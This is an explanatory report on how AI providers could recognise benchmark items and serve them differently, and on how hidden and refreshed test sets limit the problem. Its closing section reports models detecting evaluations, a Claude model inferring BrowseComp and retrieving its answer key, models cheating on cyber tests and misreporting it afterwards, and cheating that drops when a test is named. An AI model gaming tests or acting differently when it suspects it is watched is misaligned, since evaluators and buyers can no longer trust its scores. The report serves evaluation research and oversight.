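# Benchmark recognition and gaming: how AI providers could treat known tests differently, and how hidden and refreshed test sets reduce the problem

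## How outside testing works, and where a score can go wrong

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a standardised test. An evaluator puts the same questions to many models, grades the answers and publishes the scores, so that people can compare the models and follow their progress. Companies keep most of the strongest models on their own computers and sell access over the internet, so an outside evaluator has to send the test questions to the company whose model is being tested. If that company can tell test questions from ordinary traffic, it could answer them with more computing power, or with a better model, than its customers get. The published score would then not reflect what customers are buying.

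Benchmark results have affected the whole AI field before. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped cause a long slump in AI funding, which strong results on the image benchmark ImageNet helped end in 2012.

The *provider* is the company that runs a model as a service and so receives every prompt, whether or not it also trained the model. An *endpoint* is the network address through which the provider offers a particular model. A *panel* is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called *items*, that an evaluator runs on many models, usually repeatedly. The *harness* is the software that sends out the items and scores the replies.

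### The path of one item

Take GPQA-Diamond, a popular panel of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and suppose that item 57 asks which of four compounds a certain reaction will produce. (The panel is real, the item invented.)

The harness first wraps the item in a prompt template, a few lines of instructions on how to answer. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares four common implementations. One ends its prompt with "Let's think step by step", another asks for the chosen letter on the last line, and their default temperatures (the setting for how much randomness goes into each word) range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, though with only 198 questions that spread could be chance. For longer tasks, the evaluator also picks a scaffold,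 the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's result on a well-known coding benchmark by up to 11%. The evaluator makes all these choices and can see and record them.

The request then goes to the provider. It may pass through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one interface, and then one more company handles the text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider receives the question in readable form, whether it is secret or published. The provider also sees which account pays for the request. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) contrasts this with school exams, where a student forgets most of the questions. Every call to a model has to include the full test item, and the provider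 can log it.

How long a provider keeps a copy of a test question depends on its terms of service. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. For eligible customers, it offers to keep neither after processing the request, though its safety systems still evaluate each interaction, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). That promise limits what can leak into later training, but software can still read each question when it arrives, which is enough to recognize a known test.

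Item 57 may pass through a filter and a router before it reaches a model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes such a system. Automated classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and if one flags a request, for example for offensive hacking techniques, another Claude model may answer instead. Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice. Customers who call the model from their own software get a reply with a stop reason, unless they have set up a fallback model. The example shows that software that reads each request, sorts it by content and picks a model accordingly is ordinary, although this system isn't a case of benchmark gaming, because its purpose is safety and Anthropic discloses it. Such sorting can also be hidden from users. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's safety restrictions at first weakened answers without the user being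 told, until Anthropic decided to make it visible.

Next a model produces the answer. "The model" means one copy of the weights (the numbers learned in training), running on particular hardware and software. The copy may be quantised, with its weights stored at lower precision to save memory. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, warns that providers may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities". The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Much of this variation is malfunction, so an evaluator can't infer a motive from an odd score. When Epoch AI ran open models through various providers, some replies came back empty or cut off. In one case the setting for reasoning effort was lost between OpenRouter and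 Amazon's service, so all three levels performed the same.

The evaluator gets little information back from the provider. A reply in the format that Anthropic documents contains an identifier, the model's name, the answer text, the reason for stopping, and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in and out. The evaluator can measure the response time. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token in the answer and to a few alternatives. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed eleven providers in March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the top 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none.

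The provider supplies the model name in each reply. Inspect, the test harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records which model served each reply, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains, but a harness cannot verify the name it receives. *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing companies that resell model access, lists what an outsider cannot see: the weights, the training data, the code that runs the model, the provider's internal metadata and the routing logs. Cai and colleagues call this an "information asymmetry", because the provider sees the whole question and the system that answers it, while the evaluator sees only the reply and the model name attached to it.

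Finally, the harness extracts the letter from the reply and compares it with the answer key. If the item requires a free-text answer, a second model often grades it. If that model runs on another company's endpoint, that company receives the item too.

### Why everyone knows the questions

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes that statistical theory called for keeping test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use.

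Benchmark makers had good reasons to publish their questions and keep them fixed. If the questions are public, anyone can rerun the test, check the grading and find faulty questions. A public test also gives scattered research groups a common target. More than 15,000 papers, for example, report results on CIFAR-10, a small set of tiny pictures of things such as frogs and trucks. And a test has to stay the same if its scores are to show a trend. If GPQA-Diamond's questions had been replaced every spring, a rise from 60% to 70% could have meant better models or easier questions, and nobody could have told which without further work.

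The same strengths make a panel easy to identify. A provider can download the 198 questions and have their exact wording before the first request arrives. The templates used by the common harnesses are also public, so the provider can recognize the format too. Many panels also draw on older ones. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. *Benchmark recognition* means telling that a request belongs to a test. Either the provider's systems or the model itself may do this, from the wording or from other signs. Evaluators can instead keep the items unpublished and away from model developers (a *held-out panel*), or replace some or all of them on a schedule (a *refreshed panel*).

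### Four causes of an inflated score

Suppose a model scores 85% on a panel, but customers with new tasks of the same kind and difficulty get right answers 79% of the time. At least four things could cause this gap, and people often confuse them.

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, answers or close variants in the model's training data, or in what it can look up during the test. For example, a student might post item 57 and its solution on a chemistry forum, and a developer's web crawl might pick up the page. The model then gives the right letter from memory but fails on a similar reaction that no one has posted. This can happen without anyone intending it. It also doesn't require anyone to notice that a test is under way, because the model gives the memorised answer no matter who asks.

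*Overfitting to a benchmark* means improving a score through repeated choices guided by that benchmark, without a matching gain on similar new tasks. For example, a developer might train fifty variants of a model and, after each round, keep whatever raised the GPQA-Diamond score. After a year, the score could be up by eight points and performance on fresh science questions by two, even if the answers never entered the training data, because the benchmark guided the developer's decisions. Evaluators can also overfit by adjusting their prompts on the same items they use for the final result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in this sort of work.

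The next cause, *publishing only the best of many results*, can raise a score through luck alone. If twenty versions of a model each have an 80% chance of getting any given item right, their scores on 198 items will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 0.028. The highest of the twenty will typically be near 85%. A provider that reports only that score makes the model look about five points better than it is, and a rerun of the same version would probably score closer to 80%. Readers often have little to warn them, since only 16% of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reporting the highest score is harmless if the publisher discloses it. Epoch AI, for instance, states that one of its comparisons uses each model's highest score across settings and providers,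 because it wants to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

*Conditional serving* means that a provider handles requests differently when it recognises them as a test. In the simplest hypothetical case, the provider compares each prompt with a stored copy of GPQA-Diamond. It sends matches to the full model with plenty of reasoning time, and everything else to a cheaper, compressed copy under the same name.

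Conditional serving is easy to confuse with *model substitution*, which means serving a different model, or a compressed version, under the advertised name. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, write the general case as a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{served}}(y \mid x) = (1 - q(x))\,\pi_{\text{adv}}(y \mid x) + q(x)\,\pi_{\text{alt}}(y \mid x)$$

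Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ is the advertised model, $\pi_{\text{alt}}$ is the substitute, and $q(x)$ is the chance that the substitute answers this prompt. Suppose the advertised model is right 85% of the time, the substitute is right 75% of the time, and the substitute takes 60% of all requests. If $q$ is 0.6 for every prompt, customers get 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 75 = 79%, and so, on average, does the evaluator. The provider has misled customers about which model they are using, but the score is accurate for the service they receive. If $q$ instead drops to zero whenever the prompt comes from a known panel, the evaluator measures 85% while customers still get 79%. The score is inflated only because $q$ depends on $x$, which means the provider treats prompts it recognizes as tests differently. A provider could also create this kind of gap by giving customers the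 advertised model and using a stronger one for the tests.

Of the four causes, only conditional serving requires the provider to recognize a test while it is running. Contamination through training data and overfitting have already affected the model before item 57 arrives, and selective publication happens after the replies are in. Separately, a score can mislead if the model itself behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, even if the provider routes every request the same way. The causes can also add up within a single score, and the size of the gap doesn't show which of them contributed.

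A provider could handle test prompts differently from other prompts, because it sees every prompt and controls every step between question and answer. That isn't evidence that any provider has done so. But evaluators see little of this process, so they can't rule it out just because they have seen nothing suspicious.

### Who relies on the scores

Many of the people who rely on benchmark scores are buyers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. If a hospital buys a model because it scored 85%, but the model achieves only 79% in use, the hospital has paid for performance it doesn't get. It may also have turned down a competitor that would have achieved 82%.

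Cai and colleagues point out that undisclosed model substitution hinders reproducible research and can invalidate benchmark results obtained through a third party's endpoint. Hardt argues that benchmarks have contributed reliable rankings of models to science, more than reliable absolute scores, because in the ImageNet years the rankings held up from one dataset to the next while the accuracies did not. Conditional serving puts those rankings at risk because it would raise the scores of only the providers that practised it, rather than raising all scores equally.

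Gaming can also mislead regulators about a model's safety. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI oversight rests on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks that model evaluations show external validity, meaning that results under test conditions carry over to real ones. If a provider recognised a set of dangerous test requests and sent them to a more cautious model, the regulator would be measuring the refusals of a system that the public doesn't use.

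## How a provider could recognise a test and what it could change

### Recognising the wording

The simplest way to recognise a known test is to keep a copy of it. Software can turn each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions into a hash, a short code computed from the exact text, and look up the hash of every incoming prompt in a table. This costs next to nothing and almost never flags an ordinary customer by mistake. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, write the lookup as a rule:

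$$h(x) = \mathbb{1}[x \in S]$$

Here $S$ is the set of published test questions, and $h(x)$ equals 1 if the prompt $x$ is in $S$ and 0 otherwise. This simple rule defeats any audit that uses only questions from $S$.

Exact matching also fails easily, because one extra space or a new order for the four answer options produces a different hash. A provider can instead use string matching, which looks for long stretches of shared text, or embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Cai and colleagues list all three methods. If an evaluator rewrites item 57 in new words but keeps the same reaction and the same four compounds, string matching will probably miss it, but embeddings may well catch it. To avoid detection by embeddings, the evaluator would have to write a new question that asks something different.

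A provider could also recognise new test questions, because test questions tend to share a style. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with tasks for coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and run code. They trained a very simple classifier, which looks only at short runs of characters, on as few as ten leaked audit sessions. It recognised at least 99.6% of the tasks from two test suites (one written by the researchers, the other a public benchmark), while wrongly flagging 1% of real coding requests. The result held even for tasks built from templates that were not in its training data.

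The same experiment also shows that how well a test item is hidden depends on the traffic around it. Lu and colleagues built a third suite from real bug reports in 11 software projects and tested whether the classifier could pick them out from other reports in the same projects. Even with 300 leaked sessions, it scored 0.536 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the ordinary traffic came from different projects, the score rose to between 0.81 and 0.98, because the classifier could use each project's vocabulary. Coding tests can use real requests, but few customers ask a model to pick one of four compounds and put the letter on the last line, so a test question in that form is harder to hide. A provider could also use a far stronger classifier than this one, so a result near chance is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that a test would go unrecognised.

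A provider can recognise a test from the text around a question as well as from the question itself. Even secret questions look like a test if they arrive in a common harness's template. The evaluator can vary the template, but this makes scores harder to compare. Some benchmark makers also put a canary string in their files, a long random code that lets developers find the test and remove it from training data. The harness normally sends only the question, without the string. In agentic tasks, though, the model opens files, and any canary string in those files also goes to the provider. Providers already scan such material. For example, Anthropic runs its safety classifiers for Fable 5 on everything the model reads, including files and web search results.

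### Recognising the tester

A provider can recognise a test question without reading it if it comes from an account in the evaluator's name. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, therefore also registers accounts that don't use its domain and runs its tests from them. Its co-founder Micah Hill-Smith described the policy in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview.

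How well a new account hides the evaluator depends on how hard the provider looks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes an unusually thorough search. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. It linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and shared payment methods, and traced some to individual researchers. An evaluator that opens a second account but uses the same payment card and servers would be far easier to find.

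The evaluator's software can also leave traces. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that in January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools that had been imitating its coding program, Claude Code, by copying its headers, the technical labels sent with each request. An evaluator that uses a popular harness with its default settings does not disguise its requests this way.

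An evaluator can buy access to a model through a cloud platform instead of directly from its provider, but the provider may still see the test questions. AWS's *Data retention* says that for certain models, customers must let Amazon keep their data and share it with the model's provider.

Tests are easiest to recognise when a provider gives evaluators a private endpoint before a release, because everything sent there is a test. Hill-Smith called it "totally possible" that the model behind such an endpoint differs from the public one. Rewording the questions or using another account name won't help, so the evaluator has to run the test again on the public endpoint, from an account the provider can't link to the evaluator.

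Traffic patterns can reveal even a perfectly disguised evaluator. If 300 unrelated research groups all run the same panel, the provider receives the same 198 long questions, word for word, from 300 accounts, often in the same order and within a few hours. Customers hardly ever do that, so the provider could discover a panel it had no copy of by counting repeats. Anthropic used this kind of evidence against the distillers. One of their prompts might look harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

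A single evaluator can create the same pattern. Artificial Analysis repeats its tests many times to reduce the margin of error on its main index to about one point, and each repeat sends the same text again. Shuffling the items, spreading them over weeks and mixing them with unrelated requests make the pattern harder to see. Anthropic says that one network of more than 20,000 accounts was harder to detect because it mixed in other customers' requests. But a provider that keeps a hash of every prompt it has received can still detect an exact repeat.

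### How a secret question stops being secret

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 new questions, shows them to nobody and runs them on a provider's model. Text matching fails because the provider has no copy to match them against. But the test itself gives the provider all 200 questions in readable form. When the evaluator publishes the score, the provider can search its logs for a burst of exam-like questions around the test date and add them to its table of known questions. It can then recognise them the next time the evaluator uses them, perhaps on its next model. The provider doesn't receive the answer key, but it can have its strongest model or hired experts work out the answers.

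Wu and colleagues conclude that a hidden test set delays this kind of attack but does not prevent it. They suggest adding a new random element to each challenge so that the provider cannot prepare exact answers in advance. The provider can still read the challenge when it arrives and guess that it is a test. Questions sent to only one provider are still new to its competitors, unless they have reached those competitors through an aggregator or a grading model.

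Limits on data retention help, but they can change quickly. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers who had negotiated zero retention, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety, not to train new models, and would log any human access. Customers objected, and the company dropped the requirement less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Until then, anyone who ran a secret panel on those models through ordinary access left a copy with Anthropic for 30 days.

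Anthropic's replacement system keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. This better protects an evaluator's secret questions, but the provider could still keep a table of hashes without storing the full text. An evaluator that relies on a promise of deletion is trusting the company it is testing.

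### What the provider could change

Cai and colleagues set out a threat model for a dishonest provider that substitutes cheaper models to save money. With *quantization substitution*, the provider might serve a compressed copy of the real model and hope that nobody notices the small difference. With *randomized substitution*, it sends each request to the real model with probability $p$ and to the cheaper one otherwise. With *benchmark evasion*, it looks for likely test prompts and answers them with the real model, or with stored output from it, while customers get the cheaper one. It could also *limit disclosure* by withholding information, such as log probabilities, that would help outsiders detect the substitution.

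Benchmark evasion is the simplest form of conditional serving. A provider could also combine recognition with randomized substitution by raising $p$, the probability that a request reaches the real model, as traffic looks more like an audit. It would then never have to decide for certain whether a request was a test.

A provider's gain from swapping models depends on which models it swaps. Cai and colleagues measured several versions of Meta's Llama 3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The large version scored 78.2% and the small one 62.8%, so a provider that used the large version for tests and the small one for customers would overstate its score by about 15 points. A compressed copy of the large version scored 77.8%, only 0.4 points below the original. Compression sometimes lowers scores more (the small version fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems),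 but a provider whose only hidden change is compression usually has little to gain from recognising benchmarks.

The provider could also keep the model and change its settings. It could give recognised questions more time to reason, or produce several answers and return the most common one. The model name in the reply would still be true. Lu and colleagues compared coding agents that ran the same open model, Qwen3.5-27B, under different settings that an honest provider might choose, such as another reasoning mode or system prompt. Three of these settings moved the agent's behaviour further from the default than three altered versions of the model's weights did, including a heavily compressed one. They measured behaviour rather than accuracy, but their result suggests that checking only for a swapped model could miss large changes.

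If a provider has stored the correct answers to a known test, even a poor model can appear to get them right, but this doesn't work on new questions. *AgentProv* (2026), which describes a way to identify models by the tools they choose, tested substitute models trained to imitate the real model on known test prompts. The substitutes passed on those prompts but failed on new ones.

A provider wouldn't have to store many answers to change a test result. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses a fairness audit that compares how often a model gives favourable decisions to two groups. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, each altered decision moves the measured gap by half a percentage point, so a provider that is one point over the limit can pass by changing two answers. On GPQA-Diamond, correcting two answers would add one point to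 the score.

Finally, the provider could change its filters. Fable 5 has safety filters that can pass requests to a weaker model, and they catch a large fraction of questions about dual-use biology (knowledge that could help with either medicine or weapons). At launch, Anthropic was deliberately cautious and accepted that some legitimate scientific work would go to the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A biology panel run with these filters on partly measures the weaker model. If a provider quietly switched such filters off for a panel it recognised, the score would go up without any change to the main model.

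Recognition could also lower a score. A benchmark run looks a lot like distillation, since both involve many requests with a repetitive structure and a focus on valuable skills. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards to make Claude's output less useful to distillers. An evaluator mistaken for a distiller could get worse answers than an ordinary customer.

### When special treatment is legitimate

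Some special treatment is harmless or even necessary. An evaluator sending 50,000 requests may need a higher rate limit, which lets it finish sooner but doesn't change the answers. Safety testers often need filters lifted to learn what a model could do if the filters failed. Providers make such arrangements openly. OpenAI, for example, gives approved customers access to cybersecurity models, and those who want to use GPT-6 Cyber must first register the IP addresses they will send requests from, so they know that OpenAI can recognise them.

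These arrangements are legitimate as long as a reader of the score can tell what was tested. Wu and colleagues break down a provider's claim about its service into the model family, version, numerical precision, settings for generating answers, and interface behaviour. An evaluator can report all of these, along with which filters were off and whether customers can buy the same configuration. For example, "85% with the biology filters off; customers have them on" is an honest result, but reporting only the 85% would mislead buyers even if the evaluator and the provider had agreed on the arrangement in advance, because the buyers weren't part of that agreement.

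A provider can also disclose which model wrote each reply. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's blog post (Vaughan, 2026), reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex sent requests it flagged as suspicious to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that users could see this in a notice or in the model field of the logs. An evaluator could then count the answers that came from GPT-5.2 and report that number with the score.

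### How much a score could rise

Suppose the provider recognises a share $r$ of a panel's items. It answers those with accuracy $a$ and everything else, including its customers' requests, with accuracy $b$. If the recognised items are neither easier nor harder than the rest, then

$$\text{score} = ra + (1 - r)b$$

Customers get $b$ on similar tasks, so the inflation is

$$ra + (1 - r)b - b = r(a - b)$$

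If $a = 0.80$ and $b = 0.70$, a provider that recognises 95% of the items, as it might with a public panel, scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.795, which is 9.5 points more than customers get. If the evaluator hides the panel well enough that the provider recognises only 10% of it, the score is 0.71 and the inflation is one point. That is well below the standard error from chance alone, which is about 3.3 points for a score near 70% on a 198-item panel.

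An evaluator doesn't need perfect secrecy, because halving the share of recognised items halves the inflation. The main exception is stored answers, which can push $a$ up to 1. Recognising 10% of the items would then add three points instead of one.

False alarms, in which the provider's system mistakes ordinary requests for test items, also raise its costs. Suppose the full model costs five times as much to run as the cheap copy. If the system wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, their average cost rises from 1 to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04, a 4% increase that the provider can easily accept. If it wrongly flags 10%, the cost rises by 40%.

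This is why making test items look like ordinary requests helps so much. When Lu and colleagues used real bug reports and let their classifier flag 1% of ordinary reports, it caught at most 1.1% of the test items, about what random flagging would catch. A provider in that position could reach $r = 0.95$ only by also using the full model for roughly 95% of its customers' similar requests, so it would have almost stopped cheating and would save almost nothing.

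A false alarm that gives a customer a better model than expected would rarely come to light, because nobody complains about that. A stored answer sent to the wrong customer could look absurd, and lifting a safety filter for the wrong person could be dangerous. Customers soon notice when a false alarm makes the service worse. Anthropic's crackdown on imitation clients led to some mistaken automatic bans, which the company had to reverse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new safety classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

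### Would it be worth it?

Truong and colleagues note that the top place on a leaderboard can bring attention and investment, and that a bad grade on a safety benchmark can lead to a penalty. A provider could also save a lot of money by serving a cheaper model to all its ordinary customers and running the expensive one only during tests.

But a well-known developer would be taking a big risk. Employees would have to write the code that recognises the tests, keep the list of questions up to date and explain to colleagues what it is for. Any of these people could take the evidence to a journalist or a regulator. Customers could sue over false advertising, and investors could sue if the company had raised money on the strength of its scores. A table of benchmark questions used to send matching prompts to a better model would also be much harder to pass off as an accident than a wrong setting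 for reasoning effort.

Developers also have safer ways to raise a score, so secret routing seems not worth the risk for a company with a reputation to lose. Hill-Smith notes that once everyone watches a benchmark, companies direct their research at it, which he doesn't regard as cheating. He also recalls that when Google wanted Gemini 1.0 Ultra to beat GPT-4 on MMLU, it put 32 worked examples into the prompts for each topic.

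A little-known company that resells access or hosts other developers' open models has different incentives. Hosting these models is expensive. Wu and colleagues report that the smallest recommended installation of Kimi K2, for example, takes 16 high-end GPUs. If many hosts sell the same model at similar prices, one that secretly runs a cheaper model can undercut the others or keep the savings, and it has less reputation to lose. But it might not bother to recognise benchmarks if it only compresses the model, because its scores will usually stay close to the original's. It has more reason to recognise them when the substitute is so much weaker that an ordinary test would expose it.

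How customers pay also affects what a provider would want to change. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) concentrate on swapped models because, they argue, a reseller that charges by the token makes no extra profit by reducing reasoning effort. Under a flat subscription, however, every extra token costs the provider money. One user quoted by VentureBeat said that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at the metered price, when the top plan cost $200. A provider therefore has more reason to reduce reasoning for subscribers than for customers who pay by the token, and a test run only through the metered interface wouldn't detect that reduction.

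Competitors may be the best deterrent, because they have the skill to run careful tests and a strong incentive to publish an embarrassing result. Hill-Smith says no AI company has ever objected to his anonymous accounts, because each wants to be sure the others can't manipulate the results. But providers can make this scrutiny harder. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, which OpenAI had reportedly been using to benchmark its own models and test safety responses. Anthropic said this broke its rules for competitors.

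## When the model itself recognises the test

A model's score can depend on whether it recognises the test, even if the provider handles every request the same way. Language models learn from web text that includes papers about benchmarks, copies of test questions and advice on how to score well. Developers then train the models further on automatically graded tasks, many of which resemble benchmark items. A model can learn from this what a test looks like, and it may also pick up habits that show mainly on tests. This can happen without anyone at the company writing a rule for it or knowing about it. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*.

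Item 57, the invented chemistry question with four compounds, illustrates three separate abilities. A model *senses a test* if it detects that such a question, which requires one letter on the last line, probably comes from an exam rather than a working chemist. It *names the benchmark* if it identifies the question as part of GPQA-Diamond. It *has the answer* if it has memorised the solution that a student once posted, or finds that solution with a search tool during the test.

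A model can have any one of these abilities without the others. For example, it can recognise that a new question is a test even though the question is in no published benchmark, and a contaminated model can give a memorised answer without recognising that it is being tested.

### How well models sense a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes the design. The researchers collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split between tests and real use, and between plain chats and agentic tasks. They showed each transcript to nine models and asked, in five wordings, whether it came from a test. Two people did the same task for comparison.

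Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at telling test transcripts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that if you pick one transcript of each kind at random, it will rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. On agentic tasks it reached 0.95, against 0.996 for the human reviewers. Chats were harder, with the best models between 0.71 and 0.77 and the humans at 0.81. The models cited clues such as formatting and artificial web pages, and the strongest ones sometimes named a benchmark, such as MMLU or the coding test SWE-bench. The models also called transcripts tests more often than they should have.

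*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, with the test transcripts drawn from 13 benchmarks. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recognised tests better than its predecessors. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. These scores shouldn't be compared with the 2025 ones to infer a trend, because the two studies used different transcripts and questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored 0.83 in the 2025 study and 0.76 in this one.

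Both studies asked the models whether they were looking at a test. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on how often models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it otherwise. They also found that every model they tried as a judge rated ordinary conversations written by a Claude model as more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so the usual way of measuring test detection partly measures a reaction to writing style.

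UK AISI has since observed models during testing and published the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

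The 96% is how often the model considered that it might be in a test. A model can consider this and still behave exactly as it would have anyway, so the figure doesn't show how often doing so changed the model's behaviour. The figure also comes from a test of conduct. Such tests often put a model in a staged situation that includes a temptation, which may look odder than a request to fix a bug.

### From suspicion to the answer key

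BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 problems that tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes found the benchmark's answers instead. In multi-agent runs, Anthropic flagged 11 problems that the model had solved using benchmark materials. In two of them, the model first suspected it was being tested, then identified the benchmark without being told. It went on to obtain the protected answers, including the whole answer key by The Decoder's account. One such episode used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026).

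Such unintended solutions occurred in 0.87% of problems with several agents (11 of 1,266) and 0.24% with a single agent (3 of 1,266). More agents searching at once probably come across more stray material. These rates cover every answer taken from benchmark materials, however the model found it. In two of the 1,266 problems, or about 0.16%, the model inferred the benchmark and then searched for its answers.

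Correcting for the leaks barely changed the scores. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight, and the multi-agent result fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single agent, Anthropic instead marked the three suspect answers wrong, which lowered the result from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic could make these corrections only because it had the full record of what the model had done. Its original checks had missed the three single-agent cases, and someone who saw only the final answers would have counted them all as correct.

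A model can look for a benchmark's answers without naming the benchmark. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating. An evaluator who wants to know where an answer came from therefore has to check the model's actions, because neither its written reasoning nor its later account is reliable.

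### Does recognition change the score?

Suppose a model takes a share $t$ of test items for a test, and mistakes a share $f$ of similar ordinary requests for one. It has accuracy $a$ when it believes it is in a test and $b$ when it doesn't. If the items it suspects are neither easier nor harder than the others, the gap between the score and what customers get is

$$[ta + (1-t)b] - [fa + (1-f)b] = (t - f)(a - b)$$

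If $t$ is 0.96 and the model does 10 points better when it suspects a test, then suspecting a test in half of its ordinary work would mean the score is inflated by 4.6 points. If it suspects one in 90% of its ordinary work, the inflation is only 0.6 points, because customers usually get the better performance too. If the suspicion doesn't affect its accuracy, there is no inflation, however good it is at spotting tests. A detection rate like the 96% gives at most $t$, which is only one of the four numbers needed to calculate the inflation.

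The difference $a - b$ can also be negative. Models might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or guess wrongly what the evaluator wants. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The tests were long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so these tests made the models look less safe than they were.

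Hsu and Arnesen then tried to find out why. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, an agent might think the evaluator is checking whether it finishes the job, when the evaluator wants to see whether it heeds the warning. Suspicion of being tested could still matter a great deal, despite the first result. If an agent already suspects a test, telling it so adds little, so this kind of experiment will find no effect.

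A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 did find an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task built to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it rests on one task. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose of a test matters more than the bare fact of being tested. Still, a drop this large would matter to a buyer relying on an honesty benchmark.

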